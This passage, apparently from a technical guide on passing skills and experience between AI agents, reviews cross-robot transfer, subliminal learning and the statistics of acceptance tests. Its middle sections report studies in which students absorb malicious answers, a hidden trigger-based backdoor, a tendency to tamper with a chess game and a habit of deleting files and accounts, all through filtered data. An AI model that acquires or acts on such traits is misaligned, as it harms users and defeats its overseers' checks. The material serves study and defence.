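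*ASPIRE* (2026) used skills from a simulated Franka robot only as advice for an agent programming a different, real robot. When the task was lifting a can, the skills raised the agent's success from 13 to 19 out of 20 attempts and cut token use by almost 90 per cent. On a drawer task, the agent succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts with the skills and never produced a working program without them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RESET*, tested what happens when nobody adapts the program. They demonstrated each of eight tasks once on a robot called xTrainer, rebuilt the scene in a simulator and defined a test for success. A coding agent then improved a program through practice there. The researchers ran the finished programs unchanged on three other simulated robots, then let an agent practise with each robot in the same simulated scenes:

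| Robot | Programs that worked unchanged | Average success after practice | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-arm Franka | 5 of 8 | 95.5% | 76 of 80 |
| ARX LIFT2 | None | 79.5% | 61 of 80 |
| Unitree G1 | None reliably; one at 18% | 77.3% | 13 of 40 |

The Franka's arms resemble the xTrainer's, while the G1 is a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The G1 performed poorly in reality mainly because its controller shifted its body whenever its arms moved, and the simulator did not model this shift.

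The new robots also received the xTrainer's task plans and notes, but these gave no consistent advantage. On two tasks, LIFT2 scored lower when its agent started with them (84 and 70 per cent, against 94 and 84 per cent without), while G1 scored higher (80 and 100 per cent, against 74 and 92 per cent without). The practice scene and the success test were therefore the most valuable things to pass on. They let each robot develop a program for its own body, using about 30 million tokens per task. The percentages count completed tasks, and safe movement on a new robot needs its own tests.

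### Experience from another model

*CoEvolve* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the robots the same and changed the model that directed them. Two simulated G1 humanoids had to carry an object together through narrow corridors. Successful runs directed by GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied three "experience banks" of strategy notes and working code examples. GPT-5.4-mini then started five new runs with each bank.

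It placed the object once with its own bank, twice with Gemini's and never with Claude's, so the comparison rests on three successes in fifteen runs. Even if Gemini's and Claude's banks worked equally well, both successes in the ten runs with those banks would come from the same bank 44 per cent of the time.

There was also no matched test with an empty bank. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini started with no experience and completed three of five runs, although it also had to move the robots back afterwards. The settings differed too much for a direct comparison, but there is no sign in the results that borrowed experience helped.

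Two other systems in Li and colleagues' survey come closer to a full three-way comparison between models:

| System | Nothing | Inherited | Own |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR | 46.9% | 60.6% | 42.4% |
| EmbodiedEvo | 3.2% | 12.0% | 2.5% |

In both cases, another model's experience helped and the receiver's own did not. For EmbodiedEvo, the experience came from a stronger model.

### What the receiving side can inspect

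Developers can inspect robot programs and Task Memories as easily as skill files. In *RESET*, a developer can trace a failure to a particular step in the program and change that step, which isn't possible with a distilled model because it has no such steps.

To find out what the release agent will do if the registry refuses a version number, the owner can search a skill file for the rule or, with a distilled model, stage a refusal and watch. If the agent responds correctly in 50 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Every other rule needs its own trials.

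The owner can ask the sender for the training runs, the filter's rules and the exact base model. The owner may find an obvious problem in these, such as runs that skip the tests, but not the hidden traits that some training data carries. If the sender supplies only weights, the owner can't check the runs.

Training can still be worth this loss of visibility when it produces a much cheaper agent. In TinyAstral, another system in the survey, a student with 4 billion parameters replaced its teacher in the same harness and scored 62.8 per cent on simulated robot tasks, against the teacher's 63.6. But training doesn't always work better than supplying text. In a test of a method called ICAL, GPT-3.5 completed 35.1 per cent of household tasks when it looked up a set of examples and 23.2 per cent when developers trained it on the same examples. Doing both gave 35.8 per cent, hardly better than lookup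 alone.

An owner who does choose training should ask for an adapter where possible, because they can then run the same cases with and without it to see which behaviour the training changed.

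## Unwanted traits that pass through training data

The owner can read the release logs and remove every run that looks bad before training the second agent's model on them. This may not be enough, because a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that contain no reference to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

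### A preference passed on in lists of numbers

The basic experiment uses two copies of the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated it in four steps:

1. The first copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) such as "You love cats."
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that refers to the trait.
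3. The second copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of these exchanges without the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

A control student trains on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, ran similar experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are from their replication, not the original study:

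| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Prefers cats | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Prefers tigers | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Gives malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The last row is the most worrying. The teacher had a malicious system prompt but wrote only numbers, and the Qwen student then gave malicious answers almost 30 per cent of the time. But Llama learned hardly anything except the preference for owls, and results for a single trait often varied by 20 or 30 points between training runs.

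### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, reduce its core to the first two lines below, and the third follows from them:

```
teacher's outputs − original outputs  ≈  J Δ
student's first step                  ∝  Jᵀ J Δ
overlap of that step with Δ           ∝  Δᵀ Jᵀ J Δ  =  ‖J Δ‖²  ≥  0
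```

Δ is the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The argument goes as follows:

1. A model uses the same weights for every topic, so the change that made the teacher love cats also slightly alters the numbers it writes.
2. The student still has the original weights. The only difference between its numbers and the teacher's is therefore the one that the trait caused.
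3. Training reduces this difference by adjusting the weights that affect the numbers.
4. The overlap between this adjustment and the teacher's own change is a square, so it can't be negative. A small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher, unless the trait left the numbers unchanged.
5. Since the teacher's change strengthened the trait, a student step that goes partly in the same direction tends to strengthen it too, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

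Suppose a model has only two weights, and the trait raised the first by 2 and the second by 1. If each weight affects the numbers equally, the student's first step raises both by the same amount, say 0.3. This reduces the student's distance from the teacher from 2.24 to 1.84, even though the direction of the step is slightly off.

If the two models start with different weights, step 2 fails. Their numbers differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and these differences can push the student in any direction.

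The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the argument still holds over a whole training run. The teacher and student were small networks with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55 per cent of digits, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

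The overlap between the student's steps and the direction that improves digit recognition was tiny, but it was positive in 78 per cent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap, accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. They needed labelled digits to calculate what to remove, so an owner who doesn't know which trait to look for can't do this.

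### Teachers and students from different base models

The second release agent runs on another company's model, so the owner needs to know whether traits also pass between different models. According to Nature Asia, the original study found that traits passed mainly between copies of the same model, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student.

Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of three models. They made transfer as likely as they could by having each student train on the quarter of the teacher's number sequences that fitted the trait best by the student's own probabilities. These are the rates at which students preferred owls:

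| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Students based on a different model from their teacher's stayed close to the 1 per cent that Qwen and Llama had shown before training. When the teacher was malicious, each of these students gave malicious answers less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for Qwen students of a Qwen teacher.

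A shared starting point is not strictly necessary, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models whose origins are public. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
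| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These counts are much too high to be chance. Most of the gains between unrelated models were small, but some were large, including a 61-point gain by a student with different starting weights and data order. The models were tiny by current standards, with 160 million parameters in most of the Pythia tests.

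Ordinary text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect in written answers that did not depend on which model wrote the data or which one trained on them. A likely reason is that the text still contained faint clues to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading such data, and that other researchers attribute the transfer between models to these clues. Liu and colleagues cite the findings of *Covert influence between language models* (Shah, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) as consistent with weaker transfer across models.

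The owner therefore has most reason to worry if the two agents' models share a base. Product names don't reliably show whether they do. Models with different names may be adapted from the same public base model, while large and small models in the same family can't have identical weights.

### An agent that learned to delete

Unlike a preference for owls, an agent's habits can do harm. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studied a tendency to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. The researchers first trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or generating reports.

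The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including variants of "delete", "wipe" and "clean". They trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules. In each task, the model could delete something or choose another action, such as archiving or flagging for review.

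They compared it with the untrained model and two controls. One control learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

| Model | Destructive first action, plan only | Destructive first action, tools running | Episodes that destroyed something |
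|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random-task control shows that comparing students only with the untrained model would exaggerate the effect. Training on terse plans taught students to act immediately, sometimes destructively. When students could look up information before acting, the controls' first actions were nearly as safe as the untrained model's, but the deleting teacher's student still chose a destructive first action 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched control.

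The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs gave rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent for the plan-only test, and an earlier evaluation with 20 tasks had suggested larger effects. The training data were also far simpler than real agent logs. On average, the student was trained on only 145 plans of about ten words each. In a more realistic test, on Terminal-Bench, the student set the most permissive file permissions first in only 2 of 26 tasks, which could be chance.

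The results between model families are weaker still. Qwen students of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5 per cent, against 16.2 for untrained Qwen, but one of the three runs was at 3.6. Qwen had no format-matched control, and in Llama that control alone rose by almost 6 points.

Dang and colleagues also varied the number of harmless alternatives available to the student:

| Harmless alternatives | Untrained | Student | Difference |
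|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 points |
| 2 | 40.6% | 68.2% | 27.6 points |
| 5 | 9.2% | 49.9% | 40.7 points |
| 10 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 35.7 points |
| Full menu | 1.2% | 35.5% | 34.3 points |

Both models were less destructive when they had more alternatives, but adding options doesn't remove the trait. With only one alternative, the untrained model usually chose to destroy something too, which hid most of the difference between the models. A test for an inherited trait therefore needs several reasonable options.

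The student's scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests were close to those of the untrained model, so ordinary capability tests would not have exposed the problem. Explicitly forbidding destruction in the task helped, and students obeyed the ban at least 97 per cent of the time in nearly every condition.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Animal preferences and a habit of deleting are fairly simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, asked whether more complex ones could pass through unrelated data too. In each of their successful experiments, the teacher and student came from the same Qwen model:

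| Trait | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (*R*²) | Word lists and ordinary answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a linear formula |
| Counting letters | Ordinary answers | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Replying in French if the prompt has a female name | Numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with male names |
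| Trying to cheat at chess | Numbers | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The random network tests whether a student can gain an ability it lacked, whereas in letter counting the student improved an ability it already had. The student could not have learned the random network's outputs from the internet, because the researchers had just created the network. The student's *R*², the share of the variation in the outputs that a model predicts correctly, shows that it learned something, but much less than its teacher.

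The French rule is a harmless version of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. It also worked with female names the teacher had not seen in training. A tester who never used a female name would find nothing wrong with the student. In the chess experiment, the model played against a program it could beat only by tampering with the game. Control students, trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating tendency, tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

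Dubiński and colleagues say these results prove that such transfer is possible, but warn that it depends on the setup. For the random network, the French rule and chess, their main experiments trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. When they used only the teacher's text, the student learned only the answer format for the random network. The French rule did pass through text, but took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate was 8.5 per cent at the end of training. Letter counting needed only 11,000 written answers.

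They used adapters only in the attention layers, which also strengthened transfer and is not standard practice. They don't claim to know how much any of this matters in commercial training. They also tried a student from another family, Nemotron, which did not learn to count letters from the Qwen teacher's answers. It was correct 9.8 per cent of the time before training on them and 9.5 per cent after. Direct training raised this to 80.9 per cent, so Nemotron was able to learn the task.

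### What the student learns

The theorem concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, but a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Blank and colleagues therefore looked at activations, the values a model computes while it processes text. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a nearly constant direction, which they call a steering vector. Training on numbers the teacher wrote gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

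This explains why some traits don't transfer. Steering Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't change its preferences, and students didn't learn those preferences either. It also fits the weak transfer between models, since the same direction can affect the numbers differently in another model. But the explanation may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the random network, and it matched the student on familiar inputs (*R*² of 0.39 against 0.38). On inputs halfway between those used in training, the vector's *R*² fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29.

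Liu and colleagues follow the signal from the data into the student. They score each reply by its preference gap:

```
gap = log P(reply | trait prompt) − average log P(reply | neutral prompts)
```

If a list of numbers has a probability of 0.0012 when the model has been told to love owls and 0.0010 otherwise, its gap is log 1.2, or about 0.18. The teacher's replies have a positive gap on average, because it wrote them under the trait prompt. Each one may push the student slightly along what Liu and colleagues call the trait direction:

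```
total drift = accumulated push from the gaps + everything else
```

The student moves in the trait direction if the accumulated push is larger than the other effects of training. In a single step, a reply's gap only weakly predicted where the student would move, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the replies into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each, a group's average gap strongly predicted the student's drift after 200 steps, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85. A search for individual bad examples could therefore fail even though the whole set has a clear effect.

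Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling or paraphrasing the replies destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues, however, replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In three Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained, but in OLMo models only 5 to 36 per cent did, so what carries the signal may depend on the model.

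### A remedy for a known trait

If a trait builds up along one direction, training can restrict movement in that direction. Liu and colleagues measure the student's drift with a fixed set of test answers and add a penalty when it leaves a narrow corridor around its starting point:

```
loss = ordinary loss + λ × (distance outside the corridor)²
```

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero inside the corridor, so the student trains normally there. In Qwen, the penalty cut malicious answers from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent and the preference for owls from 30.7 to 1.7 per cent. The preference for dogs fell only to 13.6 per cent, still above the original 10.3. Accuracy on the number task barely changed in Qwen but fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points in Llama's animal experiments.

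The trainer must also choose the trait in advance. A corridor built for a habit of deleting files might do nothing about a habit of publishing passwords. Even a good guess may be too narrow. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits often rose more than the teacher's own trait. For example, if a teacher loves one animal, its student might come to prefer a similar animal that nobody is monitoring.

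General restrictions on training can make unwanted traits transfer more strongly. Feng, Springer and colleagues compared training all of a model's weights with training adapters of different ranks. An adapter's rank is the width of its two narrow matrices, and a lower rank gives training fewer ways to change the model. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student named cats as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time with full training and 87 per cent with a rank-1 adapter. Penalising large changes also strengthened transfer in high-rank adapters.

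These rates come from the training settings that produced the strongest transfer, so typical rates may be lower. Full training also passed on the preference when the researchers used far more data. Adapters are the easiest carrier to detach, but they may also pick up more of the sender's hidden traits.

### What a clean filter result means

Filtering is worth doing because open examples teach a trait more effectively than hidden signals. It can show that the remaining data contain nothing on the filter's list, but not that the set as a whole carries no trait. Dang and colleagues had a second language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It found only one more plan to remove, a tool call that the filter should have caught, and students trained on the remaining plans were no less destructive.

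The filter may itself add a signal to the data. It discarded 39 to 84 per cent of the deleting teacher's plans as destructive, which removed some tasks entirely. The student might learn something from which tasks are missing that it could not learn from any single plan. Students tended to be more destructive when the filter had kept a smaller share of the plans, but the teachers' traits also varied in strength, so the filter may not be the cause. With larger Qwen models, the filter kept most plans and the trait still passed on. Dang and colleagues could not determine what carried the trait.

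Rewriting the data is not a reliable fix either. Paraphrasing destroyed the signal in number data, but the effect that Draganov and colleagues studied in ordinary text survived eleven defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

The owner of the release agent can do more by testing the sending agent on ambiguous tasks before using its logs, because the sender can't pass on a bad habit it doesn't have. If several student models are suitable, one with a different base model from the sender's is safer. The finished student still needs to be tested, even after both precautions.

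### Skill files that a model only reads

These findings do not apply directly to a skill file or memory store, because subliminal learning, as these studies describe it, happens when training changes a student's weights, and reading a file does not change them. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to produce their students' new abilities with text alone. Their best written instructions raised the letter-counting score from 27.3 to 29.8 per cent, and worked examples lowered it. No prompt came close to the student's result on the random network. This evidence is indirect, because the prompts described the task openly and did not contain the teacher's unrelated output.

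A skill file can still influence an agent through its content. In the number experiments, the teacher got its trait from one sentence. A line in the release skill such as "keep the registry tidy" could lead an agent to delete old versions, but a reviewer can at least find that line and remove it.

If someone later trains a model on the agent's runs, a bias that began as a visible line in a skill could reach the new model through logs that contain no mention of it. Deleting the skill would not remove the bias from the new model's weights. An owner who may train on an agent's logs should therefore record which skills and memories the agent loaded in each run.

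## Designing a test that shows the behaviour was inherited correctly

The second agent now has the release skill, and its owner has to decide whether to let it publish packages unsupervised. A few successful releases aren't enough evidence, because the agent may have known how to do them before the transfer, or they may have been easy. The owner needs an acceptance test, with the evidence required to pass decided before the first run.

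### What the second agent has to preserve

The owner may care only about the outcome, which is that the registry lists the new version and it installs. Some steps may matter too, such as checking the build in an empty environment, because an agent that skips this check can succeed many times before a file goes missing. The owner may also set limits, such as never publishing after a failed test. The registry shows the outcome, but the owner has to check the logs to see whether the agent followed the steps and stayed within the limits. An agent that finds a better method would fail a test of exact steps, so the owner should require only steps that have a reason behind them.

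The plan also needs a rule for scoring runs that never finish. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counts timeouts as wrong answers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) leaves unfinished runs out of the score and reports a separate completion rate. An agent that finishes half its releases, all of them correctly, would score 50 per cent under the first rule and 100 per cent under the second. For an acceptance test, counting unfinished runs as failures is safer.

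Every check must also be able to fail, unlike some tests on EvoMap. The owner can test this by running the checks on a release with the templates folder deliberately removed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) similarly tested whether a set of questions could detect changes in a model's behaviour, by training models on known proportions of harmful advice and checking that the scores changed.

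### Choosing tasks and running the comparison

The test needs held-out tasks that were not used to write or revise the skill. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a skill can get worse when a system revises it against the same tests for too long. On social-reasoning puzzles, the agent scored 82.7 per cent using skills with a limit of three rounds of revision, 79.9 with five and 78.0 with ten, compared with 81.6 with no skill. Yan and colleagues think the extra rounds fitted the skills too closely to the practice tests.

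For the release agent, held-out tasks could be releases of other packages on a private test registry. They should include cases where the right action is to stop, such as a release with a failing test.

The owner then runs the three-way comparison (no skill, the inherited skill and the receiver's own) in the harness where the agent will work, because results from another harness may mean little. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of 500 programming tasks in one harness and 34.9 per cent of the same tasks in another. It also helps to alternate between the three conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that if the provider changes the model halfway through, the change affects all three.

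An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the full set of tasks ten times for each of twelve configurations. The best and worst runs of the same configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, where temperature is the setting that controls randomness in the model's choice of words. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

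An average can also hide how reliable the agent is. One agent in the study solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9 per cent at least once, but only 15.5 per cent every time. The 15.5 per cent figure is the relevant one for an owner who can't retry a release.

Kaplan recommends first comparing a model with itself. The owner can run the receiving agent twice under identical conditions and compare the results as if they came from two different agents. Any difference is noise, so a difference of similar size between the inherited skill and the agent's own skill would mean little.

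### Better, no worse or the same

The owner also has to decide what the comparison should establish. In the table, *d* is the success rate with the inherited skill minus the success rate of whatever the owner compares it with, and *m* is the largest difference the owner will ignore.

| Claim | Hypothesis to reject | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better than | *d* ≤ 0 | The 95% interval for *d* lies above 0 |
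| No worse than | *d* ≤ −*m* | The interval lies above −*m* |
| The same as | *d* ≤ −*m* or *d* ≥ *m* | The interval lies between −*m* and *m* |

The receiver should perform better with the inherited skill than without it, or there is no reason to install it. The skill should usually be no worse than one the receiver could make for itself. Matching the old agent's behaviour is a stricter requirement, since even an improvement can violate it. This requirement makes sense when people or other software depend on the new agent behaving like the old one.

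Finding no significant difference between the original agent and the one that inherited its behaviour doesn't prove that they behave the same. If the success rate falls from 70 to 65 per cent, a test with 50 independent runs of each agent would detect the drop only about 8 per cent of the time.

The owner has to choose *m* before seeing any results, because afterwards they could always find a margin that the skill passes. Kaplan's method fixes these bounds in advance, much as SkillGen's gate and Goyal and Ray's memory study did.

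Testing several claims makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. With three independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 14 per cent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair of models. The owner needs a correction if passing any one comparison would be enough, but not if the skill must pass all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether several models differ at all, which could serve as a first check on the three arms.

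### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time with its own skill, and the owner wants to know if the inherited one lowers this to 65. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (in either direction) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. With a different task for every run, the standard approximation, which *evalci* also uses, gives:

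```
runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35] / 0.05²
             ≈ 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025
             ≈ 1,370
```

The number 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent error rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The term in square brackets measures how much single runs vary, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of runs. A "no worse than" test does not need fewer runs. With a margin of 5 points and a true success rate of 70 per cent for both skills, it needs about 1,320 per arm.

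Giving both arms the same tasks reduces these numbers, because some releases are hard whichever skill the agent has. Here are invented results for 100 tasks, with one run of each task per arm:

| | Own skill succeeds | Own skill fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited skill succeeds** | 56 | 4 |
| **Inherited skill fails** | 14 | 26 |

The agent succeeds 70 times with its own skill and 60 times with the inherited one. If these were two unrelated sets of 100 tasks, the difference could easily be chance. But the 82 tasks where both skills gave the same result say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for this situation, uses only the other 18:

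```
χ² = (|14 − 4| − 1)² / (14 + 4) = 81 / 18 = 4.5
```

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the paired test detects a loss that the unpaired one misses.

### Why repeating a task is not new evidence

An owner with only 50 tasks can reach 1,370 runs by repeating each task 28 times, but the repeats give less information than runs on new tasks would. If one release always fails because of an unusual build system, for example, the owner learns no more about other releases from 28 failures than from one. How much the repeats add depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. In Mustahsan and colleagues' tests on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77.

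```
equivalent independent runs = total runs / [1 + (runs per task − 1) × ICC]
                            = 1,400 / (1 + 27 × 0.5)
                            ≈ 97
```

With an ICC of 0.5, those 1,400 runs therefore measure the agent's average success about as precisely as 97 runs on 97 different tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in their own formula for a confidence interval.

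Repeating tasks still helps, because it reduces the noise within each task. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed when both arms share them and the agent repeats each task *K* times per arm:

```
tasks = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / 0.05²
```

*ω*² measures how much the true difference between the arms varies from task to task, and *σ*² measures how much repeated runs of a task vary in each arm. Repeating each task more times shrinks only the *σ*² terms. The next table applies the formula to the fall from 70 to 65 per cent, assuming an ICC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between a task's difficulty with one skill and its difficulty with the other.

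| Design | Tasks | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each arm, one run each | 1,374 per arm | 1,374 |
| Same tasks, one run each | 825 | 825 |
| Same tasks, two runs each | 482 | 964 |
| Same tasks, five runs each | 276 | 1,380 |
| Same tasks, unlimited runs | 138 | No limit |

Under these assumptions, no amount of repetition would make up for having fewer than 138 tasks. If new tasks are easy to find, running each task once requires the fewest runs in total. Repeats become useful when tasks are scarce or the owner wants to know how consistent the agent is.

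Even different tasks may not be fully independent. Ten releases of one package probably have more in common than releases of ten packages. Miller calculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings and counts all six as one independent unit.

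Few owners will have hundreds of releases to test. With 40 tasks and five runs of each per arm, the same assumptions give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 13 points. A realistic plan for the release agent might therefore be:

```
Tasks:    40 held-out releases of different packages
Arms:     no skill, inherited, own; five runs of each task per arm
Outcome:  the version is listed and installs; unfinished runs fail
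Step:     the agent runs check_build.py before it publishes
Limit:    the agent never publishes after a failed test
Pass if:  inherited − no skill: 95% interval above 0
          inherited − own:      95% interval above −15 points
          step followed in at least 95% of inherited-skill runs
          limit never broken in those runs
```

This takes 600 runs. A skill that is as good as the receiver's own would pass the second comparison about nine times in ten. Because the 15-point margin is wide, a skill that makes the agent several points worse could also pass. An owner who can't accept that needs to test on more tasks.

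### What a total score can hide

Two agents can have the same success rate but fail at different tasks, as with the SkillGen skill that broke about as many household tasks as it fixed. The plan should therefore list the tasks that went from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

An agent can also keep succeeding after losing part of what it inherited. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*. They turned experience from six projects, such as managing a research assistant's tools, into four modules: domain knowledge, constraints learned from failures, reusable methods, and an order for introducing past cases. A new agent that received all four succeeded in every test.

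They then removed one module at a time on two diagnostic tasks. They scored the answers and counted how often certain inherited signals appeared in them, including a warning against adjusting a system's settings too early and a signal about when an agent should stop.

| | Result without the domain knowledge |
|---|---|
| Success rate, both tasks | 90% |
| Warning against premature tuning, document-search task | 20% |
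| Signal about stopping, research-assistant task | 80%, down from 100% |

An owner who checked only the success rate would see a small problem, even though the agent had mostly stopped giving one of the warnings. Removing the other modules affected different signals, including stopping rules, method templates and the order in which the agent used its experience. So when a signal disappears, the owner can first check the module it depends on.

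This study is better evidence for counting behaviours separately than for the transfer itself. The main evaluation had only 15 samples per task, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The inherited experience came from the same six kinds of project as the test tasks. Every method used the same model configuration, so the results don't show whether the signals would survive a change of model. The agents also wrote analyses instead of carrying out the work, and an agent can mention a warning without obeying it.

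Kaplan found a similar problem with totals in a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour. After training on harmful advice, two of the behaviours had clearly shifted, but the overall score had not changed. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two, because choosing those behaviours after seeing the results could have exaggerated the change.

### When there is no answer key

The registry shows whether a release succeeded, but many tasks have no such check. In OpenSkill, Yan and colleagues' system, a second language model writes substitute tests, or proxy tests. The process has five steps:

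1. A search model looks for facts that software can check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the output of a reference program.
2. The system removes the benchmark's name from its searches, so that it doesn't find the answers.
3. The verifier, a separate model session, sees the task and the agent's output files but not the agent's reasoning or code.
4. The verifier writes up to 60 exact tests, using those facts or its own calculations from the input data.
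5. If a test fails, the agent gets a report and revises the skill. The verifier can repair its own tests between rounds.

Yan and colleagues compared the final proxy results with the real, hidden tests for 84 tasks:

| | Real tests passed | Real tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy tests passed** | 33 | 25 |
| **Proxy tests failed** | 8 | 18 |

The proxy tests agreed with the real outcomes on 51 of the 84 tasks (60.7 per cent). They passed 33 of the 41 tasks that really succeeded (80.5 per cent), but only 33 of the 58 tasks they passed had succeeded (56.9 per cent). Since 49 per cent of all tasks succeeded, a proxy pass raised the probability of success by only 8 points. A proxy failure was more informative, because only 8 of the 26 tasks that failed the proxy tests had succeeded.

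The verifier usually tested the right things. In 15 sampled tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that the verifier's tests covered 120 of the 135 purposes behind the real tests. Determining the right answer is harder, however. In 11 of the 25 false passes, the output had a valid structure but was incomplete or contained wrong values. Another 12 were near misses, and in the other two, the output failed every real test. Five of the eight false failures happened because the testing process broke down.

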